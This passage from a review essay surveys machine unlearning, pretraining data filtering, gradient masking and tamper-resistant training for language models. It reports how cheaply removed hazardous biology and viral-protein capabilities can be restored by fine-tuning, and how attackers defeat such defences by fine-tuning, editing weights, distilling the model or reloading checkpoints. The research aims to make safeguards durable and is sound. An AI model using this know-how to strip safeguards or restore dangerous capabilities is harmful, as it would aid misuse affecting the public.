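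*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) tested another new unlearning method, LOCUS, by retraining models on material from the forgotten subject. All the models started retraining at about 40% on WMDP. The LOCUS model generally recovered more slowly than the others, but its score still rose substantially with further training. The paper therefore describes the result as increased resistance to recovery, not irreversible deletion.

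## Models built without a capability, and what it costs to add it

Relearning ratios use a model that was never taught the capability as the baseline because it has no hidden knowledge to recover, so all the training it needs goes into learning the capability from scratch. Data filtering produces such models, and the absolute amount of training they need to learn the capability shows how durable complete erasure would be. An unlearned model can need more training than that only if unlearning made the network worse at learning the subject.

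### Filtering hazardous biology out of a language model

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens were general web text, and the last 50 billion included more specialised and instructional material. They trained one model on all of this text and the others on versions filtered to remove text related to biological weapons.

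The filter first flags every document that contains at least two terms from a blocklist of hazardous-biology vocabulary. A small classifier can then review the flagged documents and clear the harmless ones. The strong filter skips this review and removes everything flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the first stage of pretraining and 9.4% in the last. The weak filter is identical in the first stage but uses the classifier in the last, where it removed 5.0%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

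O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology questions in WMDP, but always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on these questions, far above the 25% expected from guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version that never presents the options together, and compared the probability the model assigned to each option. On this version the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

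The experimenters then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of text about the removed topics, over about 10,000 steps. For comparison, they did the same to models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that pushes a model's internal activations on hazardous text away from their original directions. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the models with post-training safeguards.

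The two approaches differed even more clearly after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged. The filtered models had too little hidden knowledge for unrelated text to restore.

The attack used 305 million tokens, about 0.055% of the 550 billion used in pretraining, from two passes through the same documents. O'Brien and colleagues describe the models as resistant up to that point, so the figure is the limit of their test rather than a measurement of how much training the models need to relearn the capability. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, interpret the result less favourably, as the amount of training that restores the lost performance. They estimate that one such run would cost about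 50 US dollars in computing time.

O'Brien's group concedes that this is not much training in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing time, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That obstacle is much smaller when the relevant material is already public.

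Filtering also seems to work better for some targets than others. Earlier studies removed toxic text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but less well for tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, because a model needs no particular facts to show them.

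### Filtering viruses out of protein models

In an October 2026 study of protein language models, Maiwald and colleagues measured full recovery, which the language-model tests did not clearly establish. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn to fill in hidden ones. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on 315 billion tokens each. Removing every viral protein took out 0.9% of the training sequences. The strictest filter also removed proteins from other organisms that are closely related to viral ones, taking out 4.8% in total.

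Removing viral proteins from the training data raised the average error on them more in larger models. The increase was 0.006 nats (the standard unit for this kind of error) in the smallest model and 0.173 in the largest, which means the largest model gave the correct amino acid about 16% less probability. Removing their relatives as well added another 0.086 nats in the largest model. Error on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered models at every size.

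The gap widened because the unfiltered models improved more as they got larger. When predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, filtered models gained only 36% as much from the increase in size as unfiltered ones, compared with 99% as much on non-viral proteins. The unfiltered models predicted retroviruses best of any viral family, so filtering had the most to remove there, and retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the added error in the largest model.

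Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. They checked the models only at intervals, so the compute required for each is a range. The largest model required 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations), which would cost 47 to 79 dollars at their assumed prices.

A common estimate puts the computation for training at 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. For the largest model's pretraining, this gives

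6 · 3 billion · 315 billion ≈ 5,700 exaFLOPs

so restoring the capability took about 0.25 to 0.42% of what pretraining had taken. Similar estimates for the other sizes, all for the strictest filter and the slowest-recovering group of viral proteins, are:

| Weights | Compute to restore (exaFLOPs) | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | under 0.04 | at most 0.04% |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | 0.08 to 0.12% |
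| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | 0.29 to 0.33% |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | 0.25 to 0.42% |

Restoring the capability only slightly worsened the model's performance on other proteins. In the model with 650 million weights, fine-tuning raised error on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, while closing a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 nats on the viral proteins that filtering had affected most.

These figures come from one training run per model, each less than a third as long as the runs for the original models with this design. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still growing when training stopped, so longer pretraining would probably make filtering more effective. The dollar figures exclude the work of finding suitable sequences, though most of these sequences are in public databases.

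### Filtering single tokens

Document filters miss hazardous passages in otherwise harmless documents and discard harmless passages along with hazardous ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filter individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping related knowledge of biology. A classifier labels each token from the words on both sides, because "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Loss masking then leaves the medical tokens in the model's input but gives the model no gradient from predicting them, while removal also replaces them in the input with a placeholder.

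Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and compared how much computation filtered and unfiltered models needed to reach the same error on medical text. To match the largest filtered model, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of that model's computation when the filtering removed tokens, and about 1/30 when it removed documents. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

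They also fine-tuned the largest models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model, and included a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles internal activations. The RMU model needed the least text. Dividing its cost by that of each filtered model gives a relearning ratio:

| Comparison model | Its cost relative to RMU | Relearning ratio of RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.5 times | 0.67 |
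| Token filtering, loss masking | 3 times | 0.33 |
| Token filtering, removal | 13 times | 0.08 |

The conclusion about RMU therefore depends on how thoroughly the comparison model's training data was filtered. RMU looks as if it erased much of the subject when compared with document filtering, but only suppressed it when compared with token removal. Documents that pass a filter can still contain medical sentences, so a document-filtered model has learned some medicine and is an imperfect example of a model that never learned any.

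The 7,000 figure is much larger than the 13 because it measures how little medicine a model picks up from filtered text. During fine-tuning, the model gets medical text directly and learns from it far faster.

A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject even if it lacks knowledge of that subject. After identical refusal training, the model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of other requests. Rathi and Radford think the model only has to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones to do this.

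### Whether larger models are harder to restore

The protein study and the token-filtering study seem to disagree about how model size affects relearning. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their pretraining computation to relearn medicine. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens, and they say this contradicts the earlier result.

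The two studies' results may differ less than they appear to, because the studies set the length of pretraining differently. The protein models all trained on 315 billion tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, roughly in proportion to their weights. As the protein models grew 20-fold, from 150 million to 3 billion weights, the tokens needed for recovery rose two to five times, from about 0.26–0.39 billion to 0.79–1.31 billion. Because pretraining was fixed, recovery tokens as a share of pretraining tokens rose by the same factor. If pretraining had also grown 20-fold and each model had still needed as many recovery tokens as it did, that share would have fallen to between a tenth and a quarter of its value at 150 million weights. The larger models might have needed more, however, since longer pretraining widens the gap that fine-tuning has to close. Proteins and English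 text may also differ in ways unrelated to scale.

The trend in the protein models is also less certain at the largest sizes. On this measure, the ranges for 650 million and 3 billion weights overlap, so the share may have stopped rising. On mutation prediction, however, it rose from about 0.04–0.08% to 0.08–0.12%.

For someone who wants to restore a capability, the absolute amount of compute matters more than the share. In the protein models, this amount rose steeply, from under 0.04 exaFLOPs to at least 14. Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but at 3 billion weights the compute still costs less than 80 dollars.

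### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filtering depends on good labels, which are hard to get for billions of documents. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out that the O'Brien group's classifier for hazardous biology catches 98% of its targets, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. Their alternative, selective gradient masking, lets the model learn the subject but confines the knowledge to weights that the developer later deletes.

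One experiment tested this method on a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. Before training, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in each block for biology. For articles labelled as biology, the whole network made the prediction, but the program set the gradients of all unreserved weights to zero, so only the reserved weights changed. For a tenth of the other articles, the program switched off the reserved weights, which taught the rest of the network to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole network. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

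The method can work even when some of the biology text is unlabelled. Once the reserved weights have started to specialise, they respond strongly to biology, so unlabelled biology text also changes mainly those weights. Shilov and colleagues measured how much leaks into the other weights by training small models on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. When 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabelled, the finished model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

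The Wikipedia experiment measured how much biology text each filtered version of the model needed to match an ordinary model. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

| Model | Steps | Biology tokens | Ratio to strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 0.14 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 0.93 |
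| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 1 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million | 1 |

By this measure, masking erased the model's knowledge of biology, while RMU only suppressed it. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion pretraining tokens, or about 137 million, so relearning took two thirds as much biology text as the original training. That fraction is much higher than in the protein models, probably because this model was small and had learned little else that could help it relearn biology.

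The model trained with masking needed about 5 to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. Its slightly weaker general knowledge may account for some of its resistance to relearning. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model that they had stopped training early, at the same level of general performance, and the two relearning curves met in the later stages.

The reserved units also show the difference between losing capacity and losing a capability. Gradient training cannot revive the deleted units, because their weights and biases are all zero, but they made up less than 2% of each feed-forward layer, and the rest of the network could still learn biology.

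In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion weights. They added a small separate module for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, and used similar rules to decide which text trains which module. The developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run yields many models. After a small, fixed amount of fine-tuning on the missing subjects, models without the modules recovered about as little ability in those subjects as models trained on filtered data, at every size.

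The modules did better than filtering when only half of the training data was labelled. A filter can't remove unlabelled data, so the filtered model still learned much of each subject. A developer who releases the weights needs to delete the modules, not just switch them off, because turning a module back on fully restores the model's knowledge of its subject.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh network

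Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues use it to turn suppression into something closer to erasure. They first apply an ordinary unlearning method to a model. They then create a student of the same design with random weights and train it on general text to minimise

mismatch = Σᵢ tᵢ · log(tᵢ / sᵢ)

where tᵢ and sᵢ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token i. The mismatch is zero when the two agree.

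The student is trained on the teacher's outputs and never receives its weights. Suppose the teacher has unlearned Korean by a method that makes it spread its probability evenly over all tokens. If there were only four tokens, it would give each 0.25, whichever was correct. The student learns to match these outputs, which contain no information about which token a Korean speaker would expect. It therefore can't learn Korean from them, though the teacher's weights may still encode the language.

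To isolate the effect of the starting weights, Lee and colleagues added a randomly initialised student to their oracle experiment and gave it the same training as the Korean-speaking model. After being trained to match the oracle, the new student learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did, whereas the Korean-speaking model relearned it faster. The result was the same for arithmetic, where the missing skills were multiplication and division. The Korean-speaking model keeps its knowledge because the gradient is zero once its outputs agree with the oracle's, so training removes nothing further. The randomly initialised student starts without that knowledge and acquires only what the oracle's outputs contain.

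In some cases, distilling from a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning worked nearly as well as distilling from the oracle. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and some came close to models trained on filtered data. The teacher's quality affected how well the student resisted relearning. In arithmetic, one unlearning method left a teacher with 80% accuracy on the skills to keep and 1.3% on those to remove. RMU left its teacher with 62% and 6.8%, and the resulting student was less resistant to relearning.

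Training a student from scratch takes about as much computation as pretraining, but needs far fewer labels than filtering. To save computation, Lee and colleagues start the student from a copy of the unlearned model whose weights are partly mixed with random noise. More noise slowed relearning but required more distillation. At the strongest settings, the result matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

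The results on a larger model were weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights, the method slowed relearning of WMDP material but lowered general knowledge scores by about 5%. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that a longer run would make the method work as well at this size as it did on smaller models.

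### What general skills make cheap

A filtered model does not start from nothing. Roland and colleagues express its head start as a compute ratio:

compute ratio = s(loss of the tested model) / s(final loss of the ordinary model)

Here s(loss) is the number of training steps that an ordinary model, trained on all the data, needs to reach that loss. The filtered models were trained on children's stories with certain topics left out. On a missing topic, a filtered model had a ratio of 0.65, so it predicted stories on that topic as well as the ordinary model had after 65% of its training. It had already learned the grammar and vocabulary that the missing stories share with the others.

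The ratio on missing subjects falls as models get larger. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general patterns of language, which carry over to any subject, while large ones also learn details found only in text on the subject. This would explain why filtering removed more from larger models in all three studies that varied size. Those details still aren't slow to add, because the models already have the general skills needed to absorb them. Similarly, the chess models that had never learned to answer a check learned to do so with a small fraction of the training that an untrained network needed.

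A model can gain part of a missing capability without training on data about that subject. Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered model to predict the effects of mutations, using only non-viral proteins. Its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, where 1 is perfect agreement with laboratory measurements. This closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral proteins, the same training closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed well ahead, so training on non-viral proteins did not fully replace the missing data.

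Supplying the missing information in the prompt can restore some of a filtered model's capability without any training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and asked models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract, because finding an answer in a passage is a general skill. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail even with the abstract, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. A developer who keeps the weights private can offer a filtered model to everyone and restore the capability only for trusted users, by giving them access to a database on the sensitive subject.

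O'Brien's group also tried to make it harder to teach filtered models hazardous biology. They added documents with false claims about the subject to the last stage of pretraining, hoping these would interfere with learning correct information later. The models seemed to learn slightly more slowly during later fine-tuning, but the group found no convincing advantage over filtering alone. The false documents often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that text about the subject, even when wrong, made the models familiar enough with its concepts to improve their guesses.

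## Whether a capability can be locked out on purpose

Filtering and unlearning mostly preserve the general skills that let a model learn a missing subject with little training. Some researchers therefore try to block the learning itself, by training a model so that anyone who later fine-tunes it for a harmful purpose gets poor results. They want tamper resistance, meaning that a safeguard withstands a lot of further training before it fails.

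### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed an early version of this idea, which they called task blocking. They wanted a released model to be so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an adversary might as well start from random weights. They measured success as

advantage = best score of the released model after fine-tuning − best score of a random network after fine-tuning

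with the same number of examples and the same search for good training settings. Blocking works if the advantage is zero or less.

Henderson and colleagues tested this on a very small language model and a set of short biographies. The model had to remain good at identifying a person's profession but be unable to learn to identify their gender. At first the model had almost no advantage over a random network on the gender task, because a random network could learn it to over 90% accuracy from ten examples. They therefore made the task harder by replacing all pronouns with "they" and "their".

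One method simulated an adversary fine-tuning the model to predict gender at each training step, then adjusted the starting weights to make that fine-tuning fail. Simulating 16 steps was enough to keep the model's performance close to a random network's, even after up to 1,000 steps of real fine-tuning. A simpler method, which removed gender information from the model's representations without simulating any fine-tuning, did not appear to affect later learning.

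Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the approach to Llama-3-8B with a method called TAR. Its objective has two levels, because one training run takes place inside another:

inner level: θ′ = the weights after simulated harmful fine-tuning that starts from θ

outer level: choose θ to minimise λ · E[S(θ′)] + R(θ)

S is a safety loss, which is high if the model is harmful after the attack. E is the average over several kinds of simulated attack, R is the loss on material the model should keep, and λ sets the balance between S and R.

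Ordinary safety training optimises only the behaviour of the model as released. Suppose that a model with weights A answers 2% of harmful requests before an attack and 80% after it, while with weights B it answers 4% before and 10% after. Ordinary training would favour A, but the two-level objective would favour B because it also accounts for the model's behaviour after the attack.

An exact outer gradient would have to account for how every inner step depends on the starting weights. TAR avoids this by treating the movement from θ to θ′ as fixed, so it computes the gradient at θ′ and applies it to θ.

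The choice of S made a large difference. When Tamirisa's group tried to raise the attacker's loss, it rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then came back down. Rewarding uncertain predictions on hazardous text worked better, and eventually stopped the simulated attacker from making progress at any point in its 64 steps.

They then fine-tuned the protected models in up to 26 ways, for 500 steps by default, and tested them on WMDP, where guessing scores 25%.

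| Subject | Original model | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | RMU, after attacks | Other knowledge lost with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% | 12.6 points |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% | 11.7 points |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% | 7.5 points |

TAR kept hazardous knowledge far lower than RMU did, but the model also lost an average of 10.6 points on unrelated subjects. TAR did less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 73% for the standard model.

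*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) describes PATCHER, a method that makes longer simulated attacks affordable. PATCHER fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. For the next 1,000 steps, it trains the model to give safe answers both with and without that change:

loss = ½ · L(θ + δ) + ½ · L(θ)

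where L is the error on safe answers. It then computes a new δ and repeats the cycle, 15 times in all. Because it reuses each δ, the training takes only about 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training.

In the main test, the experimenters fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful answers mixed with 800 math problems. On three sets of dangerous requests, the PATCHER model then gave harmful replies 18 to 27% of the time, compared with 39 to 59% for a model with ordinary safety training. Simulating only 50 attack steps gave poor protection, and simulating more than 300 added little. PATCHER was less effective when the fine-tuning set was larger or came from a different source than the simulated attacks.

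### Models that break when misused

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, try to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the whole model. Let g_h be the gradient on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on ordinary ones. A small step of harmful fine-tuning at learning rate η changes the loss on ordinary text by about

−η · (g_h · g_b)

If the gradients of the loss on harmful answers and the loss on ordinary text point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and a training step that lowers the first loss also lowers the second. SEAM trains the model until the two gradients point in opposite directions. If their dot product is then −4 and the learning rate η is 0.01, each harmful step raises the loss on ordinary text by 0.04. SEAM also raises the loss on harmful answers in advance, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model along the way.

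Wang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B with five attacks of increasing strength. After the weakest, the SEAM model had a harmfulness score of 2.6%, compared with 47.3% for the unprotected model. After the strongest, its harmfulness score was zero, but its average score on general tests had fallen from 50.8% to 26.6%, about what guessing would give.

Further training barely repaired the damage, raising a destroyed model's general score from 24.5% to at most 25.8% after 50 passes through 10,000 new examples. An untrained network would also learn little general knowledge from so few examples, so the result doesn't show that the destroyed network had lost capacity. SEAM also ruins only the copy under attack, so the attacker can reload the file from before the attack and try again.

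### Slowing training through poor conditioning

Another approach, immunisation, slows harmful training by changing the curvature of the loss. The condition number κ is the curvature in the steepest direction divided by the curvature in the shallowest. A high κ slows gradient descent because a learning rate low enough for the steepest direction is too low for fast progress in the shallowest.

If the loss is bowl-shaped and the learning rate is the best constant one, then in the worst case each step multiplies the distance from the optimum by

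(κ − 1) / (κ + 1)

For κ = 10, this factor is 9/11, or about 0.818, and it takes about 23 steps to cut the error a hundredfold. For κ = 1,000, the factor is 999/1,001, or about 0.998, and the same improvement takes about 2,300 steps. Learning is a hundred times slower, but the error keeps shrinking because the factor is below 1 for any finite κ. The 2,300 steps are also not much of an obstacle, since the main test of PATCHER ran for 2,000.

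*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analyses when a model can have a high κ for a harmful task and a low κ for ordinary tasks. For example, a linear model might have two inputs, A and B, with variances of 4 and 1 in the ordinary task and 1 and 4 in the harmful task, so κ is 4 for both. If the model doubles B before passing it on, B's variance quadruples. The variances are then 4 and 4 in the ordinary task, so κ falls to 1, while in the harmful task they are 1 and 16, so κ rises to 16.

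*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) points out that a high κ doesn't guarantee slow learning. For example, the loss ½(1000a² + b²), where a and b are two weights, has a κ of 1,000. With a learning rate of 0.001, a model that starts at a = 1 and b = 0 has an initial gradient of 1,000 and reaches the optimum in one step. If it starts at a = 0 and b = 1, the initial gradient is 1, each step removes only 0.1% of the error, and reducing the error a hundredfold takes about 4,600 steps.

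Nguyen and colleagues therefore aim for small gradients as well as a high κ. Their method, BECON, penalises how much one short step of harmful fine-tuning would lower the harmful loss. This creates a plateau around the released weights. They report that BECON makes models more resistant to harmful fine-tuning and to relearning after unlearning, while largely preserving general performance and the ability to learn other tasks.

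Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, take the approach to an extreme with SpecDef, a method that makes the loss so sharply curved that training at normal learning rates breaks the model. Learning rates low enough to avoid this produce updates too small for the computer's arithmetic to register. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology, the strongest settings made relearning fail at every learning rate tested, while general scores changed by at most about a point. But the paper also proves that someone who understands the defence can undo it, and that the work required grows only linearly with the size of the model. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training.

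Independent tests of tamper resistance have also been discouraging. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences such as TAR, and all of them lost their safeguards while keeping most of their abilities. None of the five used SEAM, PATCHER or BECON, so the evidence for these methods comes from their designers.

### The argument for permanent safety

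These methods aim to make harmful training harder. A more ambitious argument holds that training damage could make a model permanently safe. It needs four premises:

- *Traps exist*: training can reach states that further training cannot leave.
- *Damage stays local*: developers can confine the damage to one capability.
- *Gradient descent only*: whoever trains the model next can only run gradient descent from the damaged weights.
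- *Relearning is expensive*: learning the capability anew costs a great deal.

If traps exist and the next person to train the network can use only gradient descent, that person cannot repair the damage. For the capability to stay locked out, relearning it must also take a lot of training. Otherwise, someone could leave the damage in place and teach the capability to the rest of the network.

### Whether traps exist

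The best evidence that a capability can be locked out on purpose comes from proofs that gradient descent never separates units that are exact clones or revives a unit whose weights are all zero. But these results apply only to those units, and the rest of the network can still learn.

Locking out a capability would require the whole network to start from a point where it performs the harmful task poorly and every small change to its weights makes it perform worse. Henderson's group described something like this, a model stuck in a poor local optimum for the harmful task. Rosati and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on such points. Theory suggests that they are rare in deep networks and may not always exist, and finding them is computationally intractable. Training methods that add random noise can also escape them.

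A defender of the argument could reply that a trap only has to last longer than anyone is willing to train, which a plateau or a very high κ might achieve. This is a reasonable goal, but making a capability impractical to recover is weaker than removing it permanently. The strict premise, that training can never escape the trap, has been proved only for parts of a network.

### Whether damage stays local

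SEAM offers some of the best evidence that resistance can be selective. After fine-tuning on ordinary subjects, the protected model scored 51.8% in medicine and 43.3% in mathematics and logic, while the original model scored 51.2% and 44.7%. The protected model could therefore still learn ordinary subjects, at least before anyone trained it on harmful examples.

TAR's loss of 10.6 points elsewhere is evidence that it is hard to lock out one capability without harming others. SpecDef is even less selective, because it slows training on any data. The clearest cases of irreversible unlearning also destroyed much of what the model was meant to keep.

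Zheng and colleagues explain why this may be unavoidable for closely related subjects. If the harmful and ordinary data vary most in the same directions, no choice of features can give the harmful task a high κ and the ordinary one a low κ. In the example with inputs A and B, if both tasks had the same variances, any rescaling would change κ equally for both. The result applies to linear models, but it suggests that hazardous virology would be hard to lock out, because it shares much of its vocabulary and concepts with ordinary biology.

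One reply is that selective gradient masking lets developers delete a subject with little harm elsewhere. The model would still have the general skills that help it relearn the subject, though. Damaging those skills would slow relearning but also make the model worse at everything else. The premise is therefore plausible for stored knowledge and much less so for the ability to learn.

### Whether the next person can use only gradient descent

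Most people who fine-tune a model use gradient descent from the weights they downloaded, so a defence against this would stop many casual attempts. Researchers studying tamper resistance usually assume an attacker with a limited budget. Tamirisa's group assumes the attacker won't spend a significant fraction of the original pretraining compute, and Rosati's group excludes anyone who has the resources to train from scratch or distil the model into a new one.

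Those assumptions hold for only some attackers. Someone who holds the weights can also edit them, or distil the model into a fresh network that would not inherit the trap. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that resetting parts of a network can free it from the trap, and that a malicious user could switch to an equally capable open model without the defence.

They reply that resets discard some of the compute-intensive pretraining, so escaping the trap still takes compute. That is true if the trap runs through most of the network. But for methods that slow training through curvature, the linear increase in compute that Rosati and colleagues derive suggests that escape takes much less. The premise holds only if someone other than the attacker controls the training.

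### Whether relearning is expensive

Training a capable language model from scratch is expensive, and good text on a dangerous subject may be hard to find. Filtering such text out of the training data also helps. In tests by Rosati's group, the filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues took longer to relearn hazardous biology than models protected by any of the earlier safeguards tested. Some of that difference may come from the underlying models, since the other safeguards were applied to versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

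However, an attacker rarely has to start from nothing. Restoring the largest protein model's missing knowledge of viruses cost less than 80 dollars of computing. If a defence slowed that training a hundredfold, as raising κ from 10 to 1,000 does, the cost would still be under 8,000 dollars. A block can also achieve little when a task is easy. In Henderson's original gender task, even a random network needed only ten examples.

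Restoring a capability may take more resources for larger models and for skills that depend on scarce data or expert help. Henderson and colleagues therefore distinguish the data an attacker needs from the computing. If data are plentiful, a defence can only make the attacker use more computing. Locking out could therefore work for some capabilities, but the resources needed to restore them have been small in measurements so far.

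### Three kinds of deployment

How far the argument works depends on who does the next round of training.

| Premise | Developer's own later training | Fine-tuning service | Openly released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traps exist | Only for parts of the network | Only for parts of the network | Only for parts, and users can edit them |
| Damage stays local | For knowledge, not for learning ability | For knowledge, not for learning ability | For knowledge, not for learning ability |
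| Gradient descent only | Yes, if the developer chooses | Yes, the developer enforces it | No |
| Relearning is expensive | No, but nobody is attempting it | Yes, if it exceeds the service's limits | Not for the capabilities tested |

When developers continue training their own model, they aren't trying to restore the capability, so the main danger is that ordinary training restores it by accident. Preventing this does not require making the capability permanently unrecoverable. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (April 2026) tested models after pruning, which deletes selected weights. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the pruned models' harmfulness scores were 32 to 88% lower than those of unpruned models given the same fine-tuning. The reduction was smallest in the largest of the three models, which had 32 billion weights.

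The developer would also have to keep the removed subject out of later training data, since a model can relearn it through ordinary training. Strong tamper resistance could also hinder the developer's own updates.

The argument is strongest for a fine-tuning service. Customers supply examples, but the developer keeps the weights and chooses the optimiser, learning rate and number of steps. Customers can't edit the weights or load an old checkpoint. Limiting the size of each job can also make relearning impractical. If a capability takes 300 million tokens to restore and the service accepts at most 10 million per job, one job won't be enough, though the developer would have to stop customers from continuing in further jobs. Such a limit protects refusals less, because undoing them takes far less data.

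Harmful examples may still get through in a mostly harmless dataset. In Wang and colleagues' test with 20% harmful data, the SEAM model had a harmfulness score of 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the unprotected model, and kept its general abilities. Hossain and colleagues note that a provider can also intervene during fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards. A developer with those options may not need permanent damage. Most of the protection comes from control over the weights and would be lost if the weights leaked.

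Once developers release the weights openly, they lose that control. Users can edit the weights, reset them or choose any training method, and relearning has taken few resources wherever researchers have measured it. Tamper resistance can still help against accidents and against people with little skill or patience. Rosati and colleagues recommend methods that slow training for this purpose, but say these methods offer only limited security against a determined attacker. If someone finds a way around a defence, the developer can update a hosted service but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.
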